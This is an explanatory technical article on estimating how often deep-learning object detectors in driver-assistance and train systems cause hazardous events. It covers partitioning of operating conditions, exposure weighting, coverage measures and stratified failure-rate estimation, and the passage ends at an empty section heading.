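# Estimating how often deep-learning object detectors cause hazardous events by testing across partitioned operating conditions

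## What is estimated, and why a specification is not enough

An object detector is a neural network that takes in a camera image or a laser scan and reports which objects are present and where. Driver-assistance systems, automated cars and automated trains use these networks to find vehicles, people and obstacles. Engineers collect a large set of images in which people have marked the objects, and a training procedure adjusts the network's parameters until its reports agree with the marks, so no programmer writes down the rules the network follows. The trained network is occasionally wrong, and in a moving vehicle a wrong report can lead to injury. Safety engineers therefore want to know how often the detector fails in a way that exposes people to harm. To estimate this, they divide the conditions of use into groups, test the detector in each group, and weight the results by how common each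 group is in real operation.

A car with automatic emergency braking is driving on a country road, and a truck has stopped in its lane beyond a bend. The detector has to report the truck early enough, and in roughly the right place, for the car to brake.

### When a detection counts as wrong

For each image, the detector outputs a list of detections. Each entry has a class (such as "truck"), a rectangle around the object, called a bounding box, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system ignores entries that score below a chosen cut-off. Testers check the list against labels, which are boxes that human annotators have drawn on the same image.

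The two sets of boxes almost never coincide exactly, so the tester also needs a rule for what is close enough. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the annotator's box around the truck is 200 pixels wide and 150 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 40 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 24,000 pixels and together cover 36,000, which gives 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector has found the truck. With a threshold of 0.7, also in common use, the same output counts as two errors, a missed detection because no detector box matches the labelled truck, and a false detection because the detector's box matches no label.

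A missed detection is a real object that the detector does not report, and a false detection is a reported object that is absent or badly located. Lowering the cut-off on the confidence score makes the car miss fewer trucks but brake more often for objects that are not there.

Neither error is an accident in itself. If the camera takes 20 images a second and the truck is in view for five seconds, the detector has 100 chances to detect it. Missing the truck in three scattered images will probably do no harm, because the software keeps track of objects between images. Missing it in the last 50 is more dangerous. Testers who care about safety therefore prefer to count encounters, where one encounter is one approach to one object.

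### From errors to a rate

A hazardous event is a situation in which the system's error exposes someone to harm. Failing to brake for the stopped truck is one, and so is braking hard for nothing, since the driver behind may not react in time. Much of the vocabulary for such cases comes from *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), or ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022). It covers hazards from a system that works as built but is not good enough, such as a detector that has no hardware fault or programming error but does not recognise the truck. ISO began a working draft of the second edition in July 2026. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), extends ISO 21448 and the older ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, to components that use AI. ISO gives no detailed requirements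 there for reaching an acceptably low risk, because it considers the applications too varied and the techniques too quick to change, and leaves each project to build its own safety argument. In October 2026 work began on a full series of standards, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*.

In one ISO 21448 example of a phantom detection, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is the circumstance that caused the mistake, such as how the sign looked in that light.

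The hazardous-event rate is the expected number of hazardous events per hour, per kilometre or per encounter, depending on the system. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes systems in continuous control, such as flight software, from systems that act only on demand, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. Engineers count failures per unit of time for the first kind and state a probability of failure per demand for the second. Emergency braking resembles the shutdown system, with each encounter as a demand. Multiplying the probability of failure per encounter by the number of encounters per hour gives the hourly rate. If a car met a stopped vehicle in its lane twice an hour and braked too late in one of 50,000 such encounters (both figures are invented), the rate would be one hazardous event in 25,000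 hours.

Whether that is good enough depends on the tolerable hazard rate, a railway engineering term for the highest rate that those responsible will accept. The broader equivalent in ISO 21448 is the acceptance criterion, which may be a maximum number of incidents per hour or one accident per so many kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. This figure applies to the whole vehicle, so a share of it must be allocated to the detector. One engineer in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study, described reaching reasonable requirements by running several algorithms on several sensors in parallel, since they were very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. Zhao and colleagues caution that a case that is hard for one channel is likely to be hard for another, and they regard dividing a system-level target among dependent channels as an open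 problem.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as country roads by day, up to 100 km/h, without snow. Engineers divide the ODD into non-overlapping groups of conditions called partitions, such as "stopped truck, seen from behind, in rain". The exposure weight of a partition is the share of real operation that falls into it, and all the weights together form the operational profile.

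The weights matter as much as the test results, as a toy example in Wiesbrock's *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) shows. A classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its maker has promised 90% overall. One tester collects 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%, while another collects 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Neither has made an error, yet they disagree on whether the product keeps its promise. With the real proportion in Germany, roughly four cats to three dogs, overall accuracy is 90.7%. In the same way, a detector that recognises cars more reliably than trucks will look safer or more dangerous depending on the mix of vehicles the tester recorded.

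### Why nobody can write down what a truck looks like

Engineers would not need these statistical methods if they could verify a detector the way they verify other software. For example, the specification for the part of the system that decides when to brake might require full braking whenever the distance to the object ahead, divided by the closing speed, falls below 1.5 seconds. A tester can derive cases on either side of 1.5 seconds, and a reviewer can compare the code with the specification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) points out that the standard assumes engineers have fully specified a component's behaviour and can verify each refinement against its specification, so that they can trace the code back to the hazard it guards against. Aerospace practice relies on the same assumption.

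"Report a truck whenever there is a truck" is no use as a specification for the detector, because the detector receives numbers. A colour image of 900 by 256 pixels, small by current standards, consists of 691,200 of them, and the specification would have to state which combinations amount to a truck. It would have to cover a white trailer against a white sky, a tanker at dusk, and a flatbed seen from behind with a load of timber hiding the cab. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), who work at the car supplier Bosch, write that engineers can describe a scene by its lanes, weather and vehicles, but that the combinations are practically infinite at the level of pixel distributions.

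Defining the object by its parts does not help. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) gives a formal-logic definition of a pedestrian as two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all connected. The formula is precise, but "leg" and "head" are as hard to specify in pixels as "pedestrian". Even the dictionary definition, a person going on foot, leaves out people in wheelchairs, as the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out.

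Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, use this complaint to argue for probabilistic claims. They start by observing that people use machine learning because they cannot write the specification. Classical verification would require the network's output to equal the specified output for every possible input, but for a detector nobody has those specified outputs.

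The claim is therefore weakened in three stages. The first replaces the full specification with a contract, which states that whenever certain assumptions hold, the output meets certain guarantees. For the braking car, the assumption might be that a truck stands within 80 metres and is at least half visible, and the guarantee that the detector reports it with a box no more than a few pixels off. The second stage requires the guarantee to hold, given the assumptions, only with a probability above a stated value. Because nobody can test every input, the third stage assumes, at some risk of being wrong, that a good enough score on a sample implies the required probability in the field.

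Most of their paper is about what could be wrong with that bet. For it to hold, the sample must be able to expose faults and must represent real operation, the measured score must track the probability that matters, and the result must carry over to causes of failure that nobody has thought of. Their pedestrian example gives a reason to worry. They trained a small network on street images, then masked the lower half of every pedestrian it had detected in 383 pictures from Munich. Ten of the network's internal feature maps responded to the lower body in 80 to 85% of cases when it was visible and in 5 to 25% when it was masked. The experiment measured internal activity rather than missed pedestrians, so it does not establish a dangerous fault. But it suggests that the network relies on seeing legs. An average score would not reveal this reliance, which becomes serious wherever parked cars hide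 people's legs.

The alternative to a specification is to measure failures across the conditions of use and claim a failure rate. No single test result is then enough to accept or reject the detector. Wiesbrock gives a practical reason for this approach. When a conventional program fails a test, a developer can find the faulty line and repair it, but a network has no such line. Industry seems to have moved in this direction too. An engineer in the 2023 interviews said that precise specifications for the whole driving system were hard to get, and that his company had high-level metrics for safety and comfort instead.

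### The case for partial specifications

The 2017 analysis of ISO 26262 suggested writing a partial specification when a complete one is not possible. For example, if no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, the software can reject any taller "pedestrian" as a false detection.

In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) take the idea much further by testing networks against requirements in ordinary language, each with a condition and a permitted response. One requirement, which they derived from the Virginia traffic code, is close to the braking example: if a vehicle is within ten metres, in front and in the same lane, the network must not accelerate. This rule is deliberately weaker than the law, which requires a larger gap, so any violation of the rule also breaks the law. The rule also does not specify whether the car should brake, so a network can satisfy it and still drive badly.

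The difficulty is to obtain images that meet the condition without defining "in the same lane" in pixels. Mozumder and colleagues do it in three steps:

1. A program attaches plain-language terms, such as "within 7 to 10 metres" or "in the lane to the left", to every image in the training data. For driving scenes it works from a graph of the vehicles, lanes and signals and how they relate to one another.
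2. They select the images that meet the requirement's condition and use them to fine-tune an image generator, a network that produces pictures from text.
3. They let the generator draw a thousand new pictures for the condition, run the network under test on each, and check its response with a one-line test, such as whether the commanded acceleration is zero or less.

Across 19 requirements on handwritten digits, faces and driving, 91.9% of the generated images met the stated condition, and the tests provoked failures for 17 of the requirements. The driving network output steering and acceleration rather than bounding boxes, so its failures are not strictly missed detections, but accelerating towards a vehicle ten metres away can endanger the people in it just as a missed detection can.

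Some failures came from faulty test pictures or requirements rather than from the network. One requirement was that the car should accelerate at a green light with no vehicle within ten metres ahead. The researchers inspected 30 failed pictures and found a vehicle within ten metres in every one, because the picture generator had not learned the distance. After they removed pictures with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead from the generator's training data, one test in a thousand failed, and that picture did not meet the condition either. In another case, the network failed to slow down for distant red lights, but the requirement was at fault because it did not specify a distance.

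An earlier, more ambitious project had the same problem. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) tried to prove properties of an Audi network that computes a car's next waypoint. The researchers trained a second network to recognise images in which the road bends to the right. With it they could prove that the first network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend, provided that a monitor in the car confirmed the proof's assumptions. They could not prove that the first network never suggests going straight on such a bend. Because the second network can be wrong, the proof holds only with a certain probability. Both projects used a trained network to express a condition that nobody could define in terms of pixels, so that network's errors affect their results.

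### What each approach borrows from the other

A failure count depends on a specification in two ways, the first of which is through its labels. Annotators must be told whether a parked trailer without a cab is a truck, and whether a car on the back of a recovery vehicle is one object or two. Abrecht and colleagues observe that labelling follows specifications written by people and so has the same gaps. If the instructions leave out overturned trucks, annotators may draw no box around one, and the count will then not include a detector's failure to detect it. ISO 21448 calls such a gap in the instructions an insufficiency of specification.

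The second is the pass criterion, which is easy to get wrong. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) translates "identify the pedestrian" into a rule that no box may exceed the smallest box containing the whole pedestrian by more than 10% in any dimension. On its own, that rule passes a box that covers only the pedestrian's hat, a box of the right size on the wrong side of the street, and a detector that reports nothing. The usefulness of a rate such as one failure in 100,000 encounters therefore depends on how failure is defined.

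Partial specifications have the opposite gap, because they define what must not happen but not how often it does. For two of the seven traffic rules, 99.7% of the generated pictures passed. But Mozumder and colleagues had trained the generator to resemble images from one simulated town, so the 0.3% that failed cannot be used as the failure rate for real approaches. The follow-up by Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SeFaR*, has the same limit. It starts from pictures in which the network obeys the ten-metre rule and changes only the colour or type of the vehicle ahead. Among the changes of type, a change to a truck appeared in the most failures, which is a good reason to give trucks their own partition. How much this weakness adds to the hazardous-event rate depends on how often the car comes up behind a truck, which has to be measured on real roads.

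The two methods combine fairly easily. The ten-metre rule can serve as the pass criterion and recorded approaches to stopped trucks as the sample. The share of approaches in which the car accelerates then estimates a failure probability for that partition, using a definition of failure that a traffic lawyer could check.

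## How operating conditions are divided into partitions

A failure probability for "approaches to stopped trucks" averages over rain and sunshine, straight roads and bends, so anyone who wants to use the figure must first decide how finely to divide such a group. Engineers usually list the conditions that might matter, choose a few levels for each, form every combination, and remove those that cannot occur.

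For the car with automatic emergency braking, a first attempt might look like this:

| Dimension | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Type of stopped vehicle | car, van, truck, bus, motorcycle, other | 6 |
| Pose, as seen from the camera | eight directions, 45 degrees apart | 8 |
| Road layout | straight, left bend, right bend, junction, tunnel | 5 |
| Weather and light | dry day, low sun, rain by day, fog, dry night, rain at night | 6 |

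The levels are only illustrative, but they give 6 × 8 × 5 × 6 = 1,440 partitions, which is typical of a modest scheme. Ten thousand recorded approaches would average about seven per partition, with hardly any in rare partitions such as a bus standing sideways in fog.

The table omits distance and occlusion (how much of the vehicle is hidden behind something else), although both affect a detector. Adding three levels of each would raise the number of partitions to 12,960. Distance is also hard to partition by when counting encounters, because a car approaching a truck passes through every distance band. It is simpler to put distance into the pass criterion, for example by requiring the detector to report the truck before the car is within 80 metres. Occlusion also changes during the approach, but a tester can assign each encounter one level by recording how much of the truck is visible at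 80 metres.

### Where the dimensions come from

Partitioning usually starts from a published taxonomy for describing an operational design domain. ISO 34503 sorts conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic, and the British Standards Institution and the industry body ASAM have their own taxonomies. The German research project PEGASUS produced a six-layer model: road geometry, road furniture and traffic rules, temporary modifications such as roadworks, moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital information. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, call it the most widely adopted structured model for scenario-based testing.

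The layers can be used to check for missing conditions. The 1,440 partitions cover road geometry, traffic objects and environmental conditions, but not signs, roadworks or digital information. Digital information probably does not affect camera images. Roadworks might, since a truck behind a row of cones looks different from a truck on an open road, so the engineer has to either add a level for them or explain why not.

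Shinde and colleagues at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics combine the layers with a list of 21 driving behaviours, such as emergency braking and lane changes, to obtain families of test scenarios. In their lane-change example, the vehicle needs a larger gap in rain, at night and in fog. Wet roads also lengthen the braking car's stopping distance, so the 80-metre distance in the pass criterion ought to be longer in the rain partitions.

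Taxonomies describe ordinary conditions, but a detector may well fail in unusual ones. ISO 21448 therefore expects engineers to look for triggering conditions. Czarnecki (2026) points out in *Systematizing the Unusual* that the standard gives only a limited set of examples and no systematic way to find more. His method, GOBI, borrows from the chemical industry, where safety engineers apply guidewords such as "less", "more" and "late" to each part of a process and ask what would happen.

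GOBI combines several dozen guidewords, such as "unsecured", "malfunctioning" and "exploding", with the entries of an ontology, a structured vocabulary of everything found on and around a road. For example, "separating" and "trailer" give a trailer that comes loose from its truck, and "exploding" and "manhole" give an exploding manhole, of which Czarnecki found footage. People discard the combinations that make no sense, sometimes with help from a language model, and analyse the risk of the rest. They then search public recordings, mostly from dashcams, for real instances, add anything they find that is missing from the ontology, and repeat the process. The catalogue now holds more than 300 hazardous conditions, with over a thousand recordings.

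Czarnecki relies on these recordings because the alternatives contain so few unusual events. Public datasets for automated driving consist almost entirely of normal driving, and even studies that follow ordinary drivers for months or years capture only dozens of crashes and serious near-crashes. People upload dashcam videos because something remarkable happened. That bias helps in finding dimensions but makes the videos unusable for weighting them, because the number of manhole explosions in online videos has no known relation to the number a car will encounter per million kilometres.

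Crash data have a related weakness. Most crash records come from human drivers, and a neural network may not fail in the same conditions as a tired person at night. Still, a crash type that is common on the road certainly deserves a partition, and researchers have extracted test scenarios from dashcam videos of crashes.

### Striking out impossible combinations

Some cells of the grid combine conditions that cannot occur together. For example, *ComOpT* (2021), a tool for generating driving tests, excludes left turns on a straight road. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018), an open-source toolbox, lets the user write such rules as inequalities. If "sunny" and "night" are each 1 when true and 0 when false, requiring their sum to be at most 1 excludes sunny nights.

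The example excludes rain and fog inside the tunnel, where they do not normally occur. This rules out three of the six weather levels there for each combination of 6 vehicle types and 8 poses, which removes 144 partitions and leaves 1,296. Low sun stays because a camera pointed towards the tunnel's exit can face straight into the sun.

When estimating a failure rate, engineers should exclude a combination of operating conditions only if it is impossible. A truck standing sideways across a lane is rare, but a driver can encounter one after it jackknifes. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) describes a looser filter. Software proposes combinations that the test data lack, such as "sunny with snow and a rainbow", and people screen them by how likely they are and how hard the data would be to get. That is a sensible way to plan a recording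 campaign, but cars will still encounter combinations that are merely difficult to film, so their share of the exposure has to appear somewhere in the sum used to calculate the failure rate.

### Four requirements

The partitions have to meet four requirements before anyone can add up their results.

1. **They must not overlap.** If the weather dimension had "rain" and "night" as separate levels, a rainy night would belong to both and count twice. This is why the table combines weather and light into one dimension with six mutually exclusive levels.
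2. **Together they must cover the ODD.** The table has no level for dusk or for drizzle, so the engineer must define the neighbouring levels widely enough to include them. The "other" vehicle type catches horseboxes, tractors and cranes.
3. **Each must have an exposure that someone can measure.** "Rain by day" is fine if a recording car logs its wiper setting or if weather stations cover the route. "Confusing background" is useless as a level unless two people would apply it to the same scenes.
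4. **Difficulty should be roughly uniform inside each one.** The tester will report a single failure probability for the whole partition, so the approaches in it should be about equally hard.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Suppose that 90% of the fog in the ODD is light and 10% is dense, and that the detector misses 0.1% of trucks in light fog and 5% in dense fog. The true miss rate for the fog partition is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%. A team that recorded only in light fog would report 0.1%, about one-sixth of the true rate. Wiesbrock's cats and dogs example has the same problem, but here it occurs within a single partition.

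Uniformity matters when the team chooses what to record, stages scenes on a test track or generates images, and for rare partitions there is seldom any other way to get enough data. It would not matter if the approaches in each partition were a random sample of the real ones, because the sample would then contain light and dense fog in the right proportions. Dividing fog into light and dense solves this particular problem but adds 240 partitions, or 192 if tunnels have already been excluded. Each new dimension or level makes the partitions more uniform but leaves fewer tests for each, although testers can partly compensate by concentrating tests where the risk is greatest.

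### Pairwise and projection coverage

Software testers have long faced grids with too many combinations to test. Their standard remedy, combinatorial testing, is based on the observation that many faults depend on only one or two settings. Instead of testing every full combination, they make sure that every pair of levels appears together in at least one test.

A small worked example in the toolbox paper by Cheng and colleagues describes motorway photographs by five properties: weather (three levels), day or night, inner or outer lane, curvature (three levels), and dry or wet surface. These properties have 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible combinations. Six photographs taken on the A9 near Munich cover six of them, or 8.3%. There are only 57 pairs of levels from two different properties, and the same six photographs already contain 32 of them. The software then proposes the next picture to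 take, a cloudy night on the inner lane in a dry right-hand bend, which would add seven more pairs. *ComOpT* uses the same principle to choose each new driving scenario, by solving an optimisation problem whose constraints exclude impossible combinations.

Covering all 232 pairs of levels takes far fewer tests than covering all 1,440 partitions. Each test contains one vehicle type and one pose, and those two dimensions alone form 48 pairs, so at least 48 tests are necessary. If every combination were possible, 48 well-chosen tests would be enough.

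Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, generalise the idea in two ways. They cover groups of any fixed size k, so that k = 2 means pairs and k = 3 means triples. And they let experts attach a whole-number weight to each level, to express its importance. A pair then needs as many data points as the product of its two weights, so a truck level with weight 3 and a fog level with weight 2 would require six pictures of trucks in fog. The k-projection coverage of a dataset is

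coverage = (sum over all groups of levels of min(n, w)) / (sum over all groups of levels of w),

where n is the number of data points that contain the group and w is the number required. The minimum stops a surplus of sunny motorway pictures from making up for missing fog.

In the paper's example, coverage falls quickly as k grows. With three conditions of three levels each, and a weight of 2 on every level, six data points reach 15/18 of single-level coverage but only 18/108 of pairwise coverage. Requiring only pairs or triples does keep the number of combinations manageable. Twenty conditions with three levels each produce almost 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 pairs. For triples the paper gives 10,260, which looks like an error, since there are 1,140 ways to choose three conditions and 27 combinations for each, or 30,780 in all. A carmaker could still collect that many pictures.

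Cheng and his co-authors present this as a certification measure, and their prototype generates synthetic images for a network that detects the car in front. The measure gives a team a finite list of gaps to fill. Sahu and Carlan used it, together with tests for noise and for unusual activity inside the network, to extend test data for a stop-sign recogniser and for a network that marks railway tracks in images. Both networks scored worse on the extended data than on the original, so the original scores had overstated their performance.

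A claim about a failure rate needs more than this, and coverage gives up three things that it depends on.

- With 48 tests, 1,392 of the 1,440 partitions remain empty. A detector that fails only for white trailers, seen from the side, in fog, can pass a complete set of pairs.
- One test per pair says almost nothing about a probability. A conventional program that handles an input correctly will do so again tomorrow. A detector that finds one truck in fog may miss the next, because no two pictures are the same.
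- The sample no longer resembles real driving. The weights in projection coverage express importance, which is a judgement, and the exposure weight of a partition is a measured share of operation. Simply counting failures in the covered set would give a number that depends on the arrangement of the tests.

The 48 tests were meant partly to find out whether conditions interact, so an engineer can't justify estimating a failure rate from them by assuming that each condition adds a set amount to the failure probability regardless of the others. Sahu and Carlan's procedure would distort a rate in another way, because it favors new data points that lower the score and so is designed to collect failures. Coverage is best used at the planning stage, to check that the team hasn't overlooked any pair of conditions before the expensive sampling begins.

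### Categories that suit people

All these schemes rest on the assumption that categories such as "rain", "truck" and "left bend" are the right ones for partitioning operating conditions. Ryan and McDermid (2024) dispute this in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper from the University of York. They argue that a network receives arrays of numbers, and the regions in which it works well or badly need not match the weather, markings and road users into which a person divides the scene. They show a piece of street art on a building that an object detector labelled as a bus. No reasonable list of weather and road categories would have put that wall in a separate partition.

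Ryan and McDermid's second case is the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test vehicle struck a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her and each time lost track of where she was heading. Ryan and McDermid expect that more elaborate ODD descriptions, more edge cases and more training data will "plug a few more holes" and may give engineers false confidence. They would rather examine the network to find where it works, compare that region with the human description, and handle the gaps with other safety measures or a monitor in the vehicle. They do not know how feasible this is, and they offer no experiment.

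The objection is valid but limited. The masked-legs experiment by Burton and colleagues supports it, since nobody would have thought to make "legs visible" a dimension before seeing the result. But the objection mainly affects one of the four requirements, uniformity. Human categories can still avoid overlaps, cover the ODD and have measurable exposures. If a detector has trouble with trucks in a certain livery, whatever the weather, then every truck partition contains a mixture of easy and hard trucks. A random sample of real approaches would include the livery in its true proportion, so the estimate would still be valid. A sample of staged or generated approaches might omit the livery entirely without the team knowing.

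Human categories also let a team compare successive versions of a detector. Ryan and McDermid warn that the network's actual region of competence may shift each time the developers retrain it, but a category such as "truck, from behind, in rain" means the same for every version.

### Classes computed from the network

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead derive the partitions from the network's own calculations. The University of Bremen group works on obstacle detection for driverless freight trains. Their network is a classifier that outputs a score for each type of obstacle and one for "no obstacle", but no bounding boxes, so the method does not yet cover badly located detections.

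The method first groups images into clusters, each containing all images that have the same true content and receive the same answer from the network. For example, one cluster might hold every image of a car on the track that the network labels as empty. These clusters are coarse because the network may give the same wrong answer for several unrelated reasons, so the method divides each cluster into equivalence classes.

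1. Treat an image as a point in a space with one axis per pixel value. Changing an image gradually into another traces a path through this space.
2. Write the trained network as a chain of functions, one per layer, and add a last step that sums the amounts by which the obstacle scores exceed the "no obstacle" score. The result is zero exactly when "no obstacle" has the highest score. Similar functions exist for each type of obstacle.
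3. Calculate the gradient of this function at a point, which is the direction in which the value rises fastest. A small step at right angles to the gradient leaves the value as it was. A path that consists entirely of such steps is a null curve, and the network's answer is constant along it.
4. Put two images in the same class if a null curve connects them and the answer is equally right or equally wrong all the way along.

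Finding arbitrary curves would be laborious, so the algorithm uses chains of straight segments. It processes the training and validation images one by one. An image joins an existing class if a straight segment along which the output is constant links it to a member of that class. Otherwise, it starts a new class. This sometimes splits one true class in two, which requires extra tests but does not invalidate the estimate.

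Every image in a class has the same outcome, so the failure probability within a class is either 0 or 1. The probability of a missed obstacle is the total share of images in failing classes, plus an allowance for undiscovered classes. The allowance is calculated as if every image in those undiscovered classes were a missed obstacle.

#### The test and its confidence level

Peleska and colleagues first calculate how many images a test would need without dividing them into classes. Bounding a failure probability of about 4% to within 0.1 percentage points at 99.9% confidence takes 367,702 independent images of obstacles. They consider this insufficient because images that look varied to a person may exercise the same parts of the network, so nobody can show that the sample covers the network's behavior. But independence depends on how the images were drawn, not on the network, so their concern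 is justified for hand-picked images rather than independently drawn ones.

The test with classes uses batches of randomly selected images. Each batch must be large enough to contain at least one image from every known class. If a batch misses a class, the testers enlarge the batches and regroup the images they already have. They then take the share of missed obstacles in each batch, and compute the mean m and the standard deviation s of these shares over w batches. The upper confidence bound, the value that the true probability exceeds only with a stated small chance, is

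bound = m + t × s / √w,

where t comes from Student's distribution, a standard correction for estimating the spread from few values. They set the chance of error at one in a thousand.

No public dataset of railway obstacles existed at the time, so the paper illustrates the test with invented figures. With ten types of obstacle and at most two at a time, an image can have 55 possible contents. Each has three classes of missed obstacle, which makes 165 classes, and there are another 165 for false alarms. If the detector misses obstacles in 2% of images, each missed-obstacle class receives about one image in 8,000. A batch then needs some 52,600 images on average before every class has appeared, and 90,000 were always enough in simulations. Five batches of that size contain 450,000 images. With a mean of 2.0%, a standard deviation of 0.025 percentage points and a t value of 7.173, the bound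 is about 2.1%. The paper treats 4% as tolerable for one such network, because the train would combine several independent channels.

The classes determine how large the batches must be, but after that the formula uses only the number of missed obstacles. Counting misses over the same 450,000 images without dividing them into classes would give practically the same bound. The classes are useful for arguing that the test has left nothing out.

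#### Has the test found every class?

Even if all 450,000 images fall into known classes, a rare class could remain undiscovered. To find out how rare it would have to be, Peleska and colleagues add an imaginary class to the simulation and lower its probability step by step. At one image in 10,000, every batch of 90,000 would have included it. At one in 100,000, one batch in five misses it. They conclude that any overlooked class must be at least that rare, which is negligible compared with a failure probability of 2%.

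The criterion is a little generous, since an overlooked class must have escaped all five batches, but a direct calculation confirms the order of magnitude. If 450,000 random images all fall into known classes, then with 99.9% confidence fewer than about 1.5 in 100,000 images belong to unknown classes. This bound covers all unknown classes combined, however many there are, so it is stronger than the report's own argument.

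The method therefore depends on testing eventually ceasing to turn up new classes, and there is little evidence that it does. Peleska's group tried the class construction only on a small network that recognises handwritten digits in greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. The figure of three classes per cluster in the railway example builds on that experiment. A detector for road scenes has inputs hundreds of times larger, and its images may keep producing new classes for as long as testing continues, in which case the batches would grow without limit.

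Three further assumptions deserve attention:

- **Intermediate images.** A straight line between two photographs in pixel space runs through blends of both, like a double exposure. The network gives an answer for each blend, but it is far from clear what the right answer would be, and the method requires the answer to stay right, or stay wrong, all along the line.
- **Human categories.** The list of ten obstacle types comes from an ordinary analysis of the ODD. If that analysis forgets fallen trees and the test images contain none, no calculation inside the network will bring them back.
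- **Exposure.** The share of images in each class is meaningful only if the images arrive in the proportions that a train would meet. The group expects to need extensive data augmentation, which means altering or synthesising images to enlarge the dataset, and augmented images occur in whatever proportions their makers choose.

With human-defined categories, an engineer can find out how often cars meet trucks in rain without running a detector, but cannot be sure that all trucks in rain are equally hard to detect. Peleska's classes are uniform by definition, but traffic and weather statistics don't record how often each class occurs. The classes are also specific to one trained network, so engineers must recompute them after each retraining.

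### Searching for weak subsets

A more modest answer to Ryan and McDermid keeps the human-defined categories and uses a program to look for where they are too coarse. The program takes test results in which each object is described by properties such as type, position, brightness, contrast and degree of occlusion, tries out combinations of these properties, and ranks the subsets in which failures are unusually common. In some versions, the program groups images by how similarly a neural network represents them, and a person inspects each group and tries to name what its members have in common.

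Descriptions of that detail take a lot of work to produce by hand. Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* describes work published in 2021 that generated them in simulation instead. The researchers modified CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to output the properties of every object along with the picture, and trained a network on the results to mark which pixels belong to pedestrians. Then they moved one pedestrian to many positions in an otherwise unchanged scene. Recognition got worse with distance, as expected, but it was also lopsided, so distance could not be the whole explanation. A weakness that appears under one property may come from several acting together, such as location, contrast and occlusion. The researchers left separating them to future work.

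The 2026 *SeFaR* experiments, a more recent search along named properties, exposed the driving network's weakness with trucks. The table above treats "truck" as a single level. A team could divide it into box trucks, tankers and flatbeds, and test whether the weakness applies to all trucks or only to one of these types.

Searches of this kind also flag partitions where the detector is no worse than elsewhere. Suppose a detector fails in exactly 1% of approaches in every one of the 1,440 partitions, and a team tests 50 approaches in each. About 20 partitions will show three or more failures by chance, which is at least six times the true rate. A program that ranks partitions by failure rate will put those 20 at the top of its list. The team therefore needs to search for high-risk partitions in one part of the data and estimate their failure rates using only another part.

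A confirmed weak subset becomes its own partition and needs an exposure weight like the others. If the subset can be described, for example as "flatbed truck with a load that hides the cab", someone can count such trucks on the road. If it is known only as a cluster of images that a network represents similarly, a program can run that network over unlabelled recordings from ordinary cars and count how often the cluster occurs. This measures the exposure even if no one knows what the images have in common, though knowing would help an engineer repair the weakness.

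## How partition results are combined into one rate

Once each partition has an exposure weight and a set of test results, combining them takes one line of arithmetic. If the weights are w₁, w₂ and so on, and the failure probabilities per encounter are p₁, p₂ and so on, the overall failure probability is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ.

The weights add up to 1, so p is a weighted average. Suppose 90% of the braking car's encounters with stopped vehicles happen in dry weather, 8% in rain and 2% in fog, and the detector fails in one in 10,000 dry encounters, one in 1,000 in rain and one in 100 in fog. Then p is 0.00009 + 0.00008 + 0.0002 = 0.00037, or 3.7 failures in 10,000 encounters. Fog accounts for 2% of the encounters and more than half of the failures.

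Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the tester replaces each pᵢ with kᵢ/nᵢ, the number of failures divided by the number of encounters tested in that partition. The estimate is right on average however many tests each partition receives, provided that the encounters within each one are a random sample of the real ones. Its variance is

variance = sum over partitions of wᵢ² × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / nᵢ.

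Because the weight is squared, a rare partition contributes little to the variance unless it has very few tests or a high failure probability. If the tests cover 30,000 encounters in dry weather, 3,000 in rain and 300 in fog, the probabilities above give the estimate a standard deviation of 1.3 in 10,000, and fog contributes 73% of the variance.

Neyman allocation, a rule from survey statistics, minimizes the variance for a fixed number of tests by making nᵢ proportional to wᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)). Here it puts about 22,170 of the 33,300 encounters in dry weather, 6,230 in rain and 4,900 in fog, which cuts the standard deviation to 0.74 in 10,000. A plain random sample of real operation would need about 67,000 encounters to reach the same standard deviation. The rule requires the failure probabilities, which the test is meant to estimate, so a team has to guess them from a smaller pilot test.

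If there are no failures, the estimated rate and its estimated variance are both zero, regardless of how many encounters the team tested. The variance formula therefore can't be used to judge how uncertain the estimate is.

### Bounds for few or no failures

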